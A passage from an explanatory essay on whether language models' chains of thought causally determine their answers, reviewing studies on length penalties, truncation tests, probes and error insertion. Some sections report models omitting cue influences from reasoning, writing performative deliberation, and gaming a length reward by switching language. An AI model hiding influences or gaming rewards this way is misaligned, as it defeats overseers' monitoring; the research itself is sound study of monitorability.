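The same problem arises on a smaller scale within a forward pass. The network is a stack of *layers*, stages of calculation that each pass their result to the next, and a standard model runs all of them for every token. Designers fix the number of layers before training. Training can change what a layer computes but can't remove a layer to save computation, so the amount of computation a layer uses is no evidence that the layer helps with a given token.

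Experimenters can remove layers after training, and the effect depends heavily on the task. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from two models with 8 billion parameters and gave them a multiple-choice exam. When the researchers only compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each option, just the first few layers seemed essential. When the model had to write out its answer, removing middle or deep layers also seriously reduced performance. On school mathematics, removing certain single layers lowered one model's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

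Retraining doesn't fully repair the damage from removing layers. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from a Llama model and retrained it on responses from the intact version. It kept nearly 90% of its performance on classification tasks but only 63.4% on tasks that required it to write, such as mathematics and programming. Many layers that look idle when a model picks an option are therefore needed when it writes out its reasoning. A few layers seem unnecessary even then, including some early ones in a Qwen model and some deeper ones in Llama, although both models run them for every token they write.

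## What models cut when tokens carry a price

The argument that reasoning drives a model's outputs because it takes a lot of computation assumes that training removes text that earns no reward. Ordinary training often fails to do this. Researchers can discourage such text by adding a length penalty to the reward, usually to save computation, but the penalty also tests whether the model needs its long reasoning. If it does, the penalty should leave the reasoning in place or lower accuracy. If much of the reasoning is unnecessary, the model should drop that part without losing accuracy.

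### Three ways to charge for tokens

The simplest method is a hard limit. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, took models that already wrote long chains of thought and trained them further with this reward:

reward = 1 if the correct answer appears within the first *L* tokens

reward = 0 otherwise

Ordinary training also has a maximum length, but Hou and colleagues set *L* well below what the models usually wrote. In some runs they lowered the limit from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. Like any maximum length, the limit does not reward shortening text that already fits within it.

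Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead wrote a target length into each prompt and penalised the model for missing it in either direction:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − *α* × |target − length|

They drew targets at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens and set *α* to 0.0003. If the target is 1,000 tokens, a correct response of 2,000 tokens gets a reward of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the target is 3,000 and the model solves the problem in 500 tokens, the reward is only 0.25, and padding the response with useless text until it reaches the target would raise the reward to 1. A second version, L1-Max, removes that incentive by giving correct responses more reward for finishing below the target. Both versions have been used beyond small experiments. The South Korean company Naver applied them to its own model, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK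 Technical Report* (2025).

The third method is the *group length penalty*, which the developers of the Chinese model Kimi k1.5 introduced in 2025. It compares each response with the others that the model wrote for the same problem:

*λ* = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

reward if correct = 1 + *β* × *λ*

reward if wrong = *β* × min(0, *λ*)

The constant *β* sets how much length affects the reward. If the responses range from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, *λ* is 0.5 for the shortest, 0 for a 3,000-token response and −0.5 for the longest. A wrong response can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short.

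This penalty has an effect even on problems the model always gets right, where a reward for correctness alone has none. Song and Zheng (2025), in *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded brevity only on those problems. Their model's responses became shorter, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.3 to 56.1.

### Which text disappears

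Hou and colleagues measured accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks before training with a limit and after the last stage, when the limit was 2,000 tokens:

| Model | Average length in tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 → 3,574 | 56.8% → 57.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 5,914 → 3,370 | 65.7% → 63.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 → 4,494 | 85.6% → 82.4% |

The first model cut its text by nearly two-thirds without losing accuracy. It had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output and had never been through reinforcement learning, so it probably had easy accuracy gains left to make, and these may hide some harm from the cuts. The other two models, which had already been through reinforcement learning, lost two or three points of accuracy. On the hardest benchmark, QwQ-32B could go from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with little loss, but its accuracy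 fell sharply when training shortened its output further.

To see what the first model had cut, Hou and colleagues counted certain phrases per thousand tokens in its responses. Phrases of hesitation and self-correction became much rarer, phrases of checking became slightly rarer, and phrases that signal calculation became slightly more common. They conclude that the model kept its core reasoning, which is true of the proportions. But the responses were less than half as long as before, so they contained much less calculation in total. Presumably the model had been repeating some calculations several times.

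Aggarwal and Welleck found a similar pattern when they asked one model for responses of different lengths. Words of self-correction and checking were about twice as frequent in responses of 4,096 tokens as in responses of 512. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the length doubled, so each gain took twice as many extra tokens as the last. Because the researchers set the length themselves, this is better evidence that longer reasoning helped than a correlation between length and success would be. However, the result applies to a model trained to use whatever length it is given.

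### Accuracy under three kinds of penalty

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared all three methods on three open models with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 2,200 competition mathematics problems. They then ran the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which makes five settings per model and 15 in all, from nine trained models. The table gives accuracy and average reasoning length on 500 mathematics problems:

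| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length training | 92%, 4,406 tokens | 89%, 5,497 tokens | 92%, 5,050 tokens |
| Hard limit | 91%, 1,781 | 93%, 1,061 | 93%, 3,410 |
| Group length penalty | 91%, 855 | 90%, 893 | 90%, 1,467 |
| L1, target 512 | 68%, 347 | 69%, 436 | 68%, 1,231 |
| L1, target 1,000 | 70%, 429 | 75%, 752 | 71%, 1,292 |
| L1, target 3,000 | 87%, 2,687 | 87%, 2,474 | 67%, 1,422 |

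(The L1 results for Qwen3-8B come from only 100 of the problems.)

On mathematics problems, the group length penalty removed 71–84% of the reasoning and changed accuracy by two points at most. The same models lost two to four points on a test of general knowledge. Most of their original reasoning on the mathematics problems was therefore text they could learn to do without. This is strong evidence against the idea that a chain of thought must be useful when its length isn't penalized.

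The L1 models did much worse at the two shorter targets, losing 14–24 points. Olmo3-7B's results make it doubtful that this happened because a few hundred tokens are too few. The model wrote about 1,400 tokens both after the group length penalty and under L1 with a target of 3,000, but it got 90% right after the penalty and 67% under L1. Something about the L1 training did harm beyond making the text shorter.

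### Whether shorter reasoning still predicts the model's answers

A model could keep its accuracy while its reasoning became a worse guide to its decisions. Nobody can directly observe what determined an answer, so Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness by whether the chain of thought helps someone predict what the model will do next. They used seven sets of questions. In six, the model predicts something about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes, and in the seventh it chooses whom a self-driving car should spare.

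For each question, another language model sees the original case and the tested model's answer. It then predicts the tested model's answer to a similar case, once without the chain of thought and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the chain of thought provides:

score = (accuracy with chain of thought − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen3-8B before length training, the predictors were right 68.3% of the time without the reasoning and 77.8% with it, for a score of 29.8%.

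The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. L1 shortened Olmo3-7B's reasoning by around 70%, and the model's score dropped from 38.4% to about 21%. The group length penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, but that model's score rose to 33.1%. The hard limit cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 42% and Olmo3-7B's by 29%, and left both models' scores almost unchanged.

Changes in the score followed changes in the consistency of the model's answers much more closely than changes in the length of its reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked each question ten times and measured consistency as the share of answers that matched the most common one. Across the 15 settings, the change in the score had a correlation of 0.87 with the change in consistency and 0.46 with the change in length. Inconsistent answers limit how well anyone can predict a model, whatever its reasoning contains. In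 eight of the 11 settings where the score fell significantly, the tightening of this limit accounts for more than half of the drop.

On the diabetes questions, for example, Olmo3-7B initially answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others, and in its reasoning it called glucose the deciding factor. After length training with L1 and a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes for 91% of diabetic patients, about half of prediabetic ones and a quarter of those with normal glucose. It still treated glucose as the main risk in its reasoning. The score on these questions fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

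I would be wrong to read such a fall as proof that the text had stopped driving the answers.

The score measures how well one chain of thought predicts a model's answers to related questions, which is closer to the report claim than to the content claim. A model may answer differently each time because its answer depends on the reasoning it wrote that time. The reasoning would then have a large causal effect on the answer but receive a low score.

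Inconsistency is only part of the explanation. When the change from one case to the next altered the model's answer, the reasoning slightly misled the predictors even before length training, lowering their accuracy by two or three points. In 10 of the 15 settings, length training lowered their accuracy on these cases by another three to eight points.

### Whether it still reveals outside influences

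Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested monitorability by adding a cue to the prompt and checking whether another language model could detect the cue's influence from the chain of thought alone. Some cues revealed the user's opinions, to test whether the model would adapt its advice to them. In medical questions, other cues favoured a wrong option, for example by claiming that most colleagues believed it.

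The scoring allows for the chance that a model would have given the cued answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer 20% of the time without the cue and 60% with it. The cue then accounts for at least two-thirds of the cued answers, so the monitor gets full credit for detection if it flags two-thirds of them. False alarms lower the score, which runs from 0 to 1.

When the cue was the user's opinion, no setting scored more than 0.08 below the original model, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. On the medical questions, most settings lost 0.1 or less, but L1 with a target of 512 tokens lost more than 0.2 on all three models (Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62). The loss depended on how much training had shortened the reasoning relative to the original model. Absolute length predicted it poorly, since Olmo3-7B at this target wrote more than Qwen3-8B did under the hard limit but scored 0.49,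 while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

These results are milder than Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Aligned, orthogonal or in-conflict*. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that Kaufmann's team argued that length penalties reduce monitorability, and confirmed it on toy tasks by penalizing reasoning above a fixed length. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect from penalizing word count, although their models learned to exploit the reward by reasoning in Chinese. Each of those studies tested a single penalty. The large losses on the medical questions suggest that Kaufmann and colleagues were right about severe compression, but the other settings show that a moderate penalty need not do much harm. These results don't cover long agentic tasks, because the models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues could train were too weak for them.

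### Reasoning that vanished without a penalty

Idle text can also disappear when training doesn't penalize length. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds. With ordinary GRPO and a reward for correct answers and format, the model's responses shrank to almost nothing over 400 training steps, but its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 65.2% to 75.2%.

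GRPO's bias towards shorter correct responses may have contributed. The task probably mattered too, because a model can answer many of these questions by recognising a sound, and writing out steps helps little with that.

Yu and colleagues then added a reward for reasoning that another model judged to meet a list of criteria. Without a length penalty, responses kept growing, since more text could satisfy more criteria. A penalty kept the length stable and raised accuracy on the same benchmark from 77.2% to 78.0%. The same model could therefore learn to produce almost no reasoning or a great deal of it on the same questions, depending on what else earned reward.

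### What a long chain of thought is worth as evidence

A long chain of thought is evidence that the reasoning matters only if idle reasoning would be less likely to be long. Some illustrative figures, which nobody has measured, show how much a penalty changes this. Suppose we start with even odds that a model's reasoning matters to its answers. If it matters, the probability of a long chain of thought is 0.8. If it is idle and tokens are free, the probability is 0.6. After seeing a long chain of thought:

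P(matters | long) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57%

This is hardly better than the even odds we started with. Now suppose that training charged for tokens, and that this lowers the probability of long idle reasoning from 0.6 to 0.2:

P(matters | long) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

The evidence multiplies the odds by 1.33 in the first case and by 4 in the second. A penalty usually shortens useful reasoning too, which weakens the effect. If the penalty also lowers the 0.8 to 0.5, the result is 71%.

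The type of penalty matters as much as its presence. A hard limit of 4,000 tokens doesn't penalize a 2,000-token response, so the answer for that response stays near 57%. An L1 target of 3,000 tokens rewards the model for reaching 3,000 whether or not the text helps. Idle reasoning might then be as likely to be long as useful reasoning, in which case we couldn't use length to tell them apart.

Even the 80% is only the probability that the text does something that earns reward. The text might supply useful intermediate results, help through the extra forward passes regardless of its content, or, under a reward like the one Yu and colleagues used, simply satisfy the judge. A length penalty applies equally in all three cases.

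A length penalty can also leave in text that doesn't affect most answers. Under L1, a check that runs 20 tokens beyond the target lowers the reward by 20 × 0.0003 = 0.006. If the check corrects one answer in every hundred responses, it raises the average reward by 0.01, which is more than the penalty, so training should keep it. In any given response, the check would still usually have no effect on the answer.

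A reward for correct answers also doesn't encourage a model to disclose what influenced it. An admission such as "my colleagues favour this option, so I will choose it" uses tokens without making the answer more accurate. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that such admissions became rarer on the medical questions under the tightest L1 target. Among responses in which Qwen3-8B gave the cued answer, the share whose reasoning did not mention the cue rose from 6% to 40%. For Qwen3-4B, the share that mentioned the cue only as support for a clinical argument rose from 11% to 37%. The reasoning that remains under a strong length penalty can therefore still leave out or play down a cause of the answer.

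## Testing by cutting the reasoning short

Training with a length penalty produces a new model that writes different text, so we can't use it to learn whether a particular chain of thought from the original model affected the answer. A more direct test is to stop the original model's reasoning partway and make it answer at once. If it gives the same answer as it does with the full reasoning, it didn't need the missing part to reach that answer.

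### How the truncation test works

Researchers call this a *truncation test*. Versions differ in detail, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. Let the model write its whole chain of thought and its final answer.
2. Split the chain of thought into steps, usually sentences or paragraphs.
3. Give the model the prompt again with only the first few steps, followed by the marker that ends its reasoning and the opening words of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
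4. Record the answer and how probable the model makes it.
5. Repeat this for every possible stopping point, from no reasoning to all of it.

The step after which the forced answer stays the same as the final answer is the *commitment boundary*. In the triangle problem from the first section, with invented probabilities, the record might look like this:

| Last sentence the model sees | Forced answer | Probability |
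|---|---|---|
| None | 17 cm | 0.30 |
| "We need the third side." | 17 cm | 0.35 |
| "The hypotenuse is the square root of 169, which is 13." | 30 cm | 0.90 |
| "The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30." | 30 cm | 0.98 |
| "Wait, let me check that again." | 30 cm | 0.98 |

Without any reasoning, the model would have added only the two given sides, so the text up to and including the sentence about the hypotenuse made a difference. The last two sentences didn't change the answer.

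Cutting the reasoning short is an intervention on the text, so it can reveal a causal contribution that correlation can't. It also uses only sentences the model wrote, which avoids the problem that Wang and Reid had with rewritten reasoning. But the opening words of the answer push the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating. Cutting the text also removes both its content and the forward passes that produced it, so if the answer changes, we can't tell which of the two mattered.

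### Reading the answer from the activations

The test is slow because a chain of thought with 200 sentences needs 201 forced answers. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. It can estimate the eventual answer while the model is still writing, without interrupting it.

However, the network may never use information that a probe can read. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on the activations just before the reasoning began, using questions with two possible answers. For five small models without special training in reasoning, the probes could usually predict the answer well. When the researchers pushed the activations in the direction the probe had found, the answers often flipped. They repeated this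 with GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. On questions about anachronisms, the probe was still very accurate, but pushing in its direction flipped hardly any more answers than pushing in an unrelated one. The network may not have relied on that direction, or the method may work badly on reasoning models.

A probe can also pick up the word that the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and probed its activations just before it first named a wrong one. One probe identified that wrong candidate 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained on the same activations to find the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. In Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice questions, the final answer was instead easier to read than the option the model would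 name next, even before the reasoning had mentioned any option. So upcoming words don't explain every successful probe, but a successful probe doesn't by itself show when a model settled on its answer.

Forced answers are better evidence on this point because the model itself has to turn the information into an answer. The most convincing results come from using both methods.

### Early answers to easy questions

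In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared probes and forced answers with a text monitor, a separate language model that read the reasoning so far and judged whether it had reached a final answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires graduate-level science and often several steps.

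On MMLU, probes and forced answers predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster the probe improved than the monitor. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, so on the harder questions the monitor, which reads the text, improved at almost the same rate as the probe, which reads the activations. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227.

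They call reasoning *performative* when the model is internally confident of an answer but keeps writing as if it were undecided. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had assigned the final answer over 90% probability since before the first sentence. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe at first predicted an answer that was right for Python 2. When the model noted that the question was about Python 3, both the text and the probe's prediction switched.

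Stopping the model as soon as the probe was confident enough would save up to 80% of its tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. The savings depend on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. At settings that kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's original accuracy, the savings were 68% on MMLU and 50% on GPQA-Diamond.

DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt less often when it seemed to have settled on an answer. In the MMLU responses where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation in 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in the other responses. Boppana and colleagues think these remarks reflect real uncertainty. The difference partly supports this, but the model still expressed a fair number of doubts when the probe's confidence stayed high.

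### The commitment boundary

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) applied the truncation test sentence by sentence to GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. They used two sets of competition mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. They located the commitment boundary at the sentence that produced the largest jump in the model's confidence. For GPT-OSS on the easier mathematics problems, this jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so the answer usually emerged in one step.

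Gemma often reached its boundary after 13–23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS after 43–68%. Before the boundary, GPT-OSS sometimes became confident in a different answer and then abandoned it. On the easier mathematics problems, responses in which this happened were more than twice as long as the others. After the boundary, the models wrote words such as "wait" and "but" about as often as before it, so a reader can't use these signs of hesitation to locate the boundary.

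Scalena and colleagues then tested the two sides of the boundary separately. They took GPT-OSS's reasoning on the harder mathematics problems, changed some of the numbers in it by up to 5, and forced an answer. The table shows how often the original answer survived:

| Share of numbers changed | Changed before the boundary | Changed after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

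The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When the researchers changed numbers before the boundary, they also cut off everything after it, so the model had no chance to correct the changes. When they changed numbers after the boundary, the intact derivation was still in the model's context.

### Task difficulty or model family

The two teams disagree about what determines how much reasoning comes after the answer settles. Boppana and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the question. They also found that the answer was readable earlier in larger versions of DeepSeek-R1, as we would expect if the same question is easier for a larger model. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more, because Gemma's answer settled earlier than GPT-OSS's on every set of problems.

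Part of the disagreement probably arises because Scalena and colleagues dropped every response to a question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning. Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning on those questions, so dropping them would make difficulty look less important. The model also matters in Boppana and colleagues' own results, since on GPQA-Diamond the text lagged behind the activations much more for GPT-OSS than for DeepSeek-R1.

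Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, kept the easy questions. They forced an answer after every sentence on four kinds of task and ignored brief flips, counting a change only if the new answer lasted for several sentences. Averaged over the tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions. When it did change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The table gives results for two of the tasks, with GPT-OSS 20B at two settings that control how much it reasons:

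| Task and model | Answer never changed | Share of reasoning after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Qwen3-4B | 67% | 43% |
| Multiple choice, GPT-OSS 20B, medium | 61% | 31% |
| Multiple choice, GPT-OSS 20B, high | 64% | 46% |
| Numerical answer, Qwen3-4B | 24% | 52% |
| Numerical answer, GPT-OSS 20B, medium | 13% | 28% |
| Numerical answer, GPT-OSS 20B, high | 15% | 52% |

In these results, the task most affects whether the reasoning changes the answer at all, while the model and its setting most affect how long the reasoning continues after the answer settles. At the high setting, GPT-OSS looks much like Qwen. Scalena and colleagues ran GPT-OSS at medium, so the behavior they attribute to its model family may be partly due to that setting. The model can also affect whether the answer changes. When the task was to write a search query, Qwen3-4B kept its first query on 63%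 of questions and GPT-OSS on at least 97%.

"Difficult" problems also include both those a model can solve and those it can't. On recent competition mathematics problems, which the model mostly solved, Datta and colleagues found that 33% of the reasoning came after the model last changed its answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions of which the model got only 5% right, 67% did. A model may stop changing its answer because it has found the solution or because nothing it can write will help, and a truncation test gives the same result in both cases.

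### Whether the remaining text is epiphenomenal

The text after the boundary evidently affects the network's answers, because when Scalena and colleagues changed half the numbers in it, 28% of the answers changed. Sufficiently misleading text can therefore override an answer that had already settled. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", but it isn't literally so, since no change to epiphenomenal text would affect the answer.

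"Redundant" would be a better word. Removing the text leaves the answer unchanged because the text normally agrees with what came before, but corrupting it gives the network new content and can change the answer. The text's causal contribution therefore depends on which alternative it is compared with. Scalena and colleagues qualify the term themselves, noting that the later text might adjust the model's confidence, help with follow-up questions or have served some purpose during training, none of which a forced answer would reveal.

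They left out questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so the remaining cases were ones where the early part of the text was likely to matter. We therefore can't use their results to estimate how often a whole chain of thought is redundant. Datta and colleagues' results suggest that such redundancy is common on multiple-choice questions, where most forced answers never changed. When Qwen3-4B had to choose a software tool from a list, it picked the same tool with no reasoning as with all of it in about 99% of cases.

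### Checks that work like insurance

Calling the later text useless has a more basic problem. When researchers define the boundary as the last change of answer, the text after it can't contain a change. If a model rechecks its work and corrects a mistake, the boundary moves to that correction, and the successful check counts as useful. Only the checks that found no mistake remain in the supposedly useless part, so that part would look useless even if checking were extremely valuable.

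Suppose that rechecking catches an error in 3 of every 100 responses and never introduces one. Cutting it out would make no difference to 97 responses, yet rechecking raises accuracy by 3 percentage points. It works like the trait in the earlier example that protects an animal from a rare drought. It is also easy to miss. The probability that an experimenter who examines 20 responses finds no effect at all is:

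0.97^20 ≈ 54%

With 100 responses it is still about 5%.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching a possible answer to problems from five mathematics benchmarks. This text took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points. More than 90% of the time, a further round of reasoning left the answer unchanged. Although the gain is small for so much computation, training that doesn't penalize token use would still tend to keep this later reasoning.

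Some checks probably have little effect on answers, even on average. According to *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), checking after the first answer corrected only five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, and all five were formatting fixes. Checks on intermediate steps seem to help more. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that when a model explicitly corrected a step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%.

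Past rechecks can also help predict which new ones will be useless. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Verification Dilemma* that 85–95% of rechecks only confirmed an earlier result. They built a record of past rechecks and, whenever a model started a new one, looked up whether similar ones had ever found an error. If none had, they inserted a short message telling the model to move on. This saved up to 20.3% of tokens while maintaining accuracy, so at least the skipped checks weren't protecting against errors on the problems tested.

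### Separating idle text from rarely needed checks

To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to create a situation that needs a check. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, created one by planting arithmetic errors, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in models' reasoning and letting them continue. In ordinary runs, the models reached a correct answer from faulty reasoning at a rate of at most 1.9%. After a planted error, Qwen3-4B openly recovered in its reasoning on 42.7% of school mathematics problems and 81.9% of competition problems. Ordinary runs alone would have given little evidence of this ability.

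Three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output behaved differently. On the school problems they openly corrected the error less than 6% of the time, but in 55–78% of cases they gave the right final answer although their reasoning still led to the wrong one. So recovery from an error doesn't prove that the written checking was responsible. A full experiment needs a comparison in which the model gets no opportunity to check:

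1. Collect responses up to the point where the model first states a possible answer, and note which of these answers are wrong.
2. Plant errors in some of the others, so that there are enough wrong answers to study.
3. From the same point, force an answer in some runs and let the model continue freely in others.
4. Compare how often each group ends with the right answer.

If the later text is idle, free continuation will rescue no more wrong answers than a forced stop, even after a planted error. If it is a rarely needed check, free continuation will rescue many more, while making almost no difference when the first answer was right. The average benefit is then:

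gain in accuracy = *e* × (*r*continue − *r*stop) − (1 − *e*) × *d*

Here *e* is the share of first answers that are wrong in ordinary use, and the two *r*s are the shares of wrong answers that end up right in each group. The last term accounts for harm, where *d* is the additional share of right answers that the model makes wrong by continuing. Suppose 5% of first answers are wrong, 62% of those end up right when the model continues and 2% when it stops, and continuing does no harm. The gain is then 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, the 3 points in the insurance example.

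The rescue rates in this formula should come from the model's own mistakes. A planted error such as 3 + 4 = 6 is probably easier to notice than an error the model made because it misunderstood the problem. Planted errors can therefore show that a model can check its work, but they may overstate how much the checking helps.

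## Testing by changing or removing single steps

To test whether the answer depends on one particular step, researchers put an error into that step, delete it, or have the model write it again. They can also leave the text unchanged and replace the corresponding internal activations. A truncation test can't isolate one step's effect because it removes everything after the cut.

### Inserting an error

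Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a chat model with 175 billion parameters, which wrote about four sentences of reasoning per question. In one test, they cut the reasoning short. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the chat model continued the reasoning from that point.

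In one question, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the second model changed the 24% to 20%, the chat model calculated 20% of 30% and got 6%. That was not among the options, so it chose 4.67%.

How often this happened depended heavily on the task. The table shows half of the eight, with the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the cut or the mistake could fall:

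| Questions | Changed by a cut | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% → 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% → 43% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 12% | 23% | 71% → 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 2% | 7% | 96% → 96% |

On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but rarely improved the score. So reasoning can affect answers without having an effect that training would reward.

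If the answer changes to the one the error implies, as it did with the televisions, the content of the step influenced the answer, at least in the edited text. A change to some unrelated answer is weaker evidence, because the edit may just have disrupted the model. If the answer doesn't change, the model may never have used the step, may have corrected the error, or may have got the same information from the question or from elsewhere in the reasoning.

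Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to separate these cases. They took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 22.3% on exam questions (MMLU) and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Difficulty seems to matter more than the kind of error, since numerical errors misled the model 3.9% of the time on school problems and 64.5% of the time on hard multi-step arithmetic. The 40.9% is probably too high, because people who checked a random sample from the harder tasks found a rate of 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. The order of the three benchmarks stayed the same.

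In the other continuations, Gemma got back to the right answer, but it was hard to tell how. Jia and Mu had a language model sort these continuations, and the share it classified as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions they gave it.

Measuring confidence can reveal an effect that an unchanged answer hides. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step, removed everything after it, and recorded how far the right answer's score still exceeded that of its best rival:

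reliance = 100 × (margin with intact reasoning − margin with corrupted reasoning) / |margin with intact reasoning|

On a set of logic puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.3. Gemma-2-9B got 99% of the puzzles right but scored −52.5, which means that corrupting its reasoning made it more confident of the correct answer. High scores are harder to interpret, because some of the lost confidence may come from the missing text rather than the error.

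### Copying a written answer

Solutions to GSM8K problems usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave Qwen 2.5-3B complete worked solutions and asked for the final answer. Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered accuracy from 97% to 21%, which would normally suggest that the model relies mostly on the late steps. When Garcia removed the answer line but kept all the reasoning, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, a drop about 19 times smaller.

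A second experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table shows how often the same model gave the correct answer:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The answer line mattered far more than the reasoning above it. This effect is weaker in larger models. In similar tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model always followed a wrong answer line, Phi-4 (14 billion) did so 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did so 1% of the time.

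If a model copies its answer from the answer line in its reasoning, a test can overstate or understate a step's importance. Corrupting the answer line makes the end of the reasoning look vital, while deleting an earlier step and leaving the answer line in place makes that step look useless. The error tests by Lanham and colleagues and by Jia and Mu are less vulnerable to this distortion because the model had to write its own ending after the error. The truncation test is more vulnerable because, on the algebra problems, the model rarely gave its eventual answer before the last two sentences, and the last sentence typically named the chosen option.

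The solutions in these experiments came from the benchmark, so the results show how a model reads a finished solution. They don't show that the reasoning had no effect when a model wrote it. When Garcia looked at models writing their own solutions, fewer than 5% of the answers were settled early.

### Necessary and sufficient steps

A step is *necessary* if deleting it, with all the other text kept the same, changes the answer. It is *sufficient* if the model still gives its original answer when that step is the only one left. Suppose a model works on the triangle with sides of 5 cm and 12 cm and writes two helpful sentences:

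- A: "The hypotenuse is the square root of 169, which is 13."
- B: "5, 12 and 13 form a well-known right triangle, so the third side is 13."

Deleting sentences might give these results:

| Sentences left | Answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 30 cm |
| A only | 30 cm |
| B only | 30 cm |
| Neither | 17 cm |

If two sentences in a model's reasoning serve the same purpose, neither is necessary on its own. An experimenter who deleted one sentence at a time would report a necessity of zero for each, although the model gets the problem wrong when both are deleted.

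Garcia's results include a real case that looks like this. Qwen 2.5-3B got 6% of the problems right without a worked solution. When given a solution with no answer line, it got about 90% or more right, whichever third of the solution Garcia corrupted. The solution therefore greatly improved accuracy even though no single third of it was necessary.

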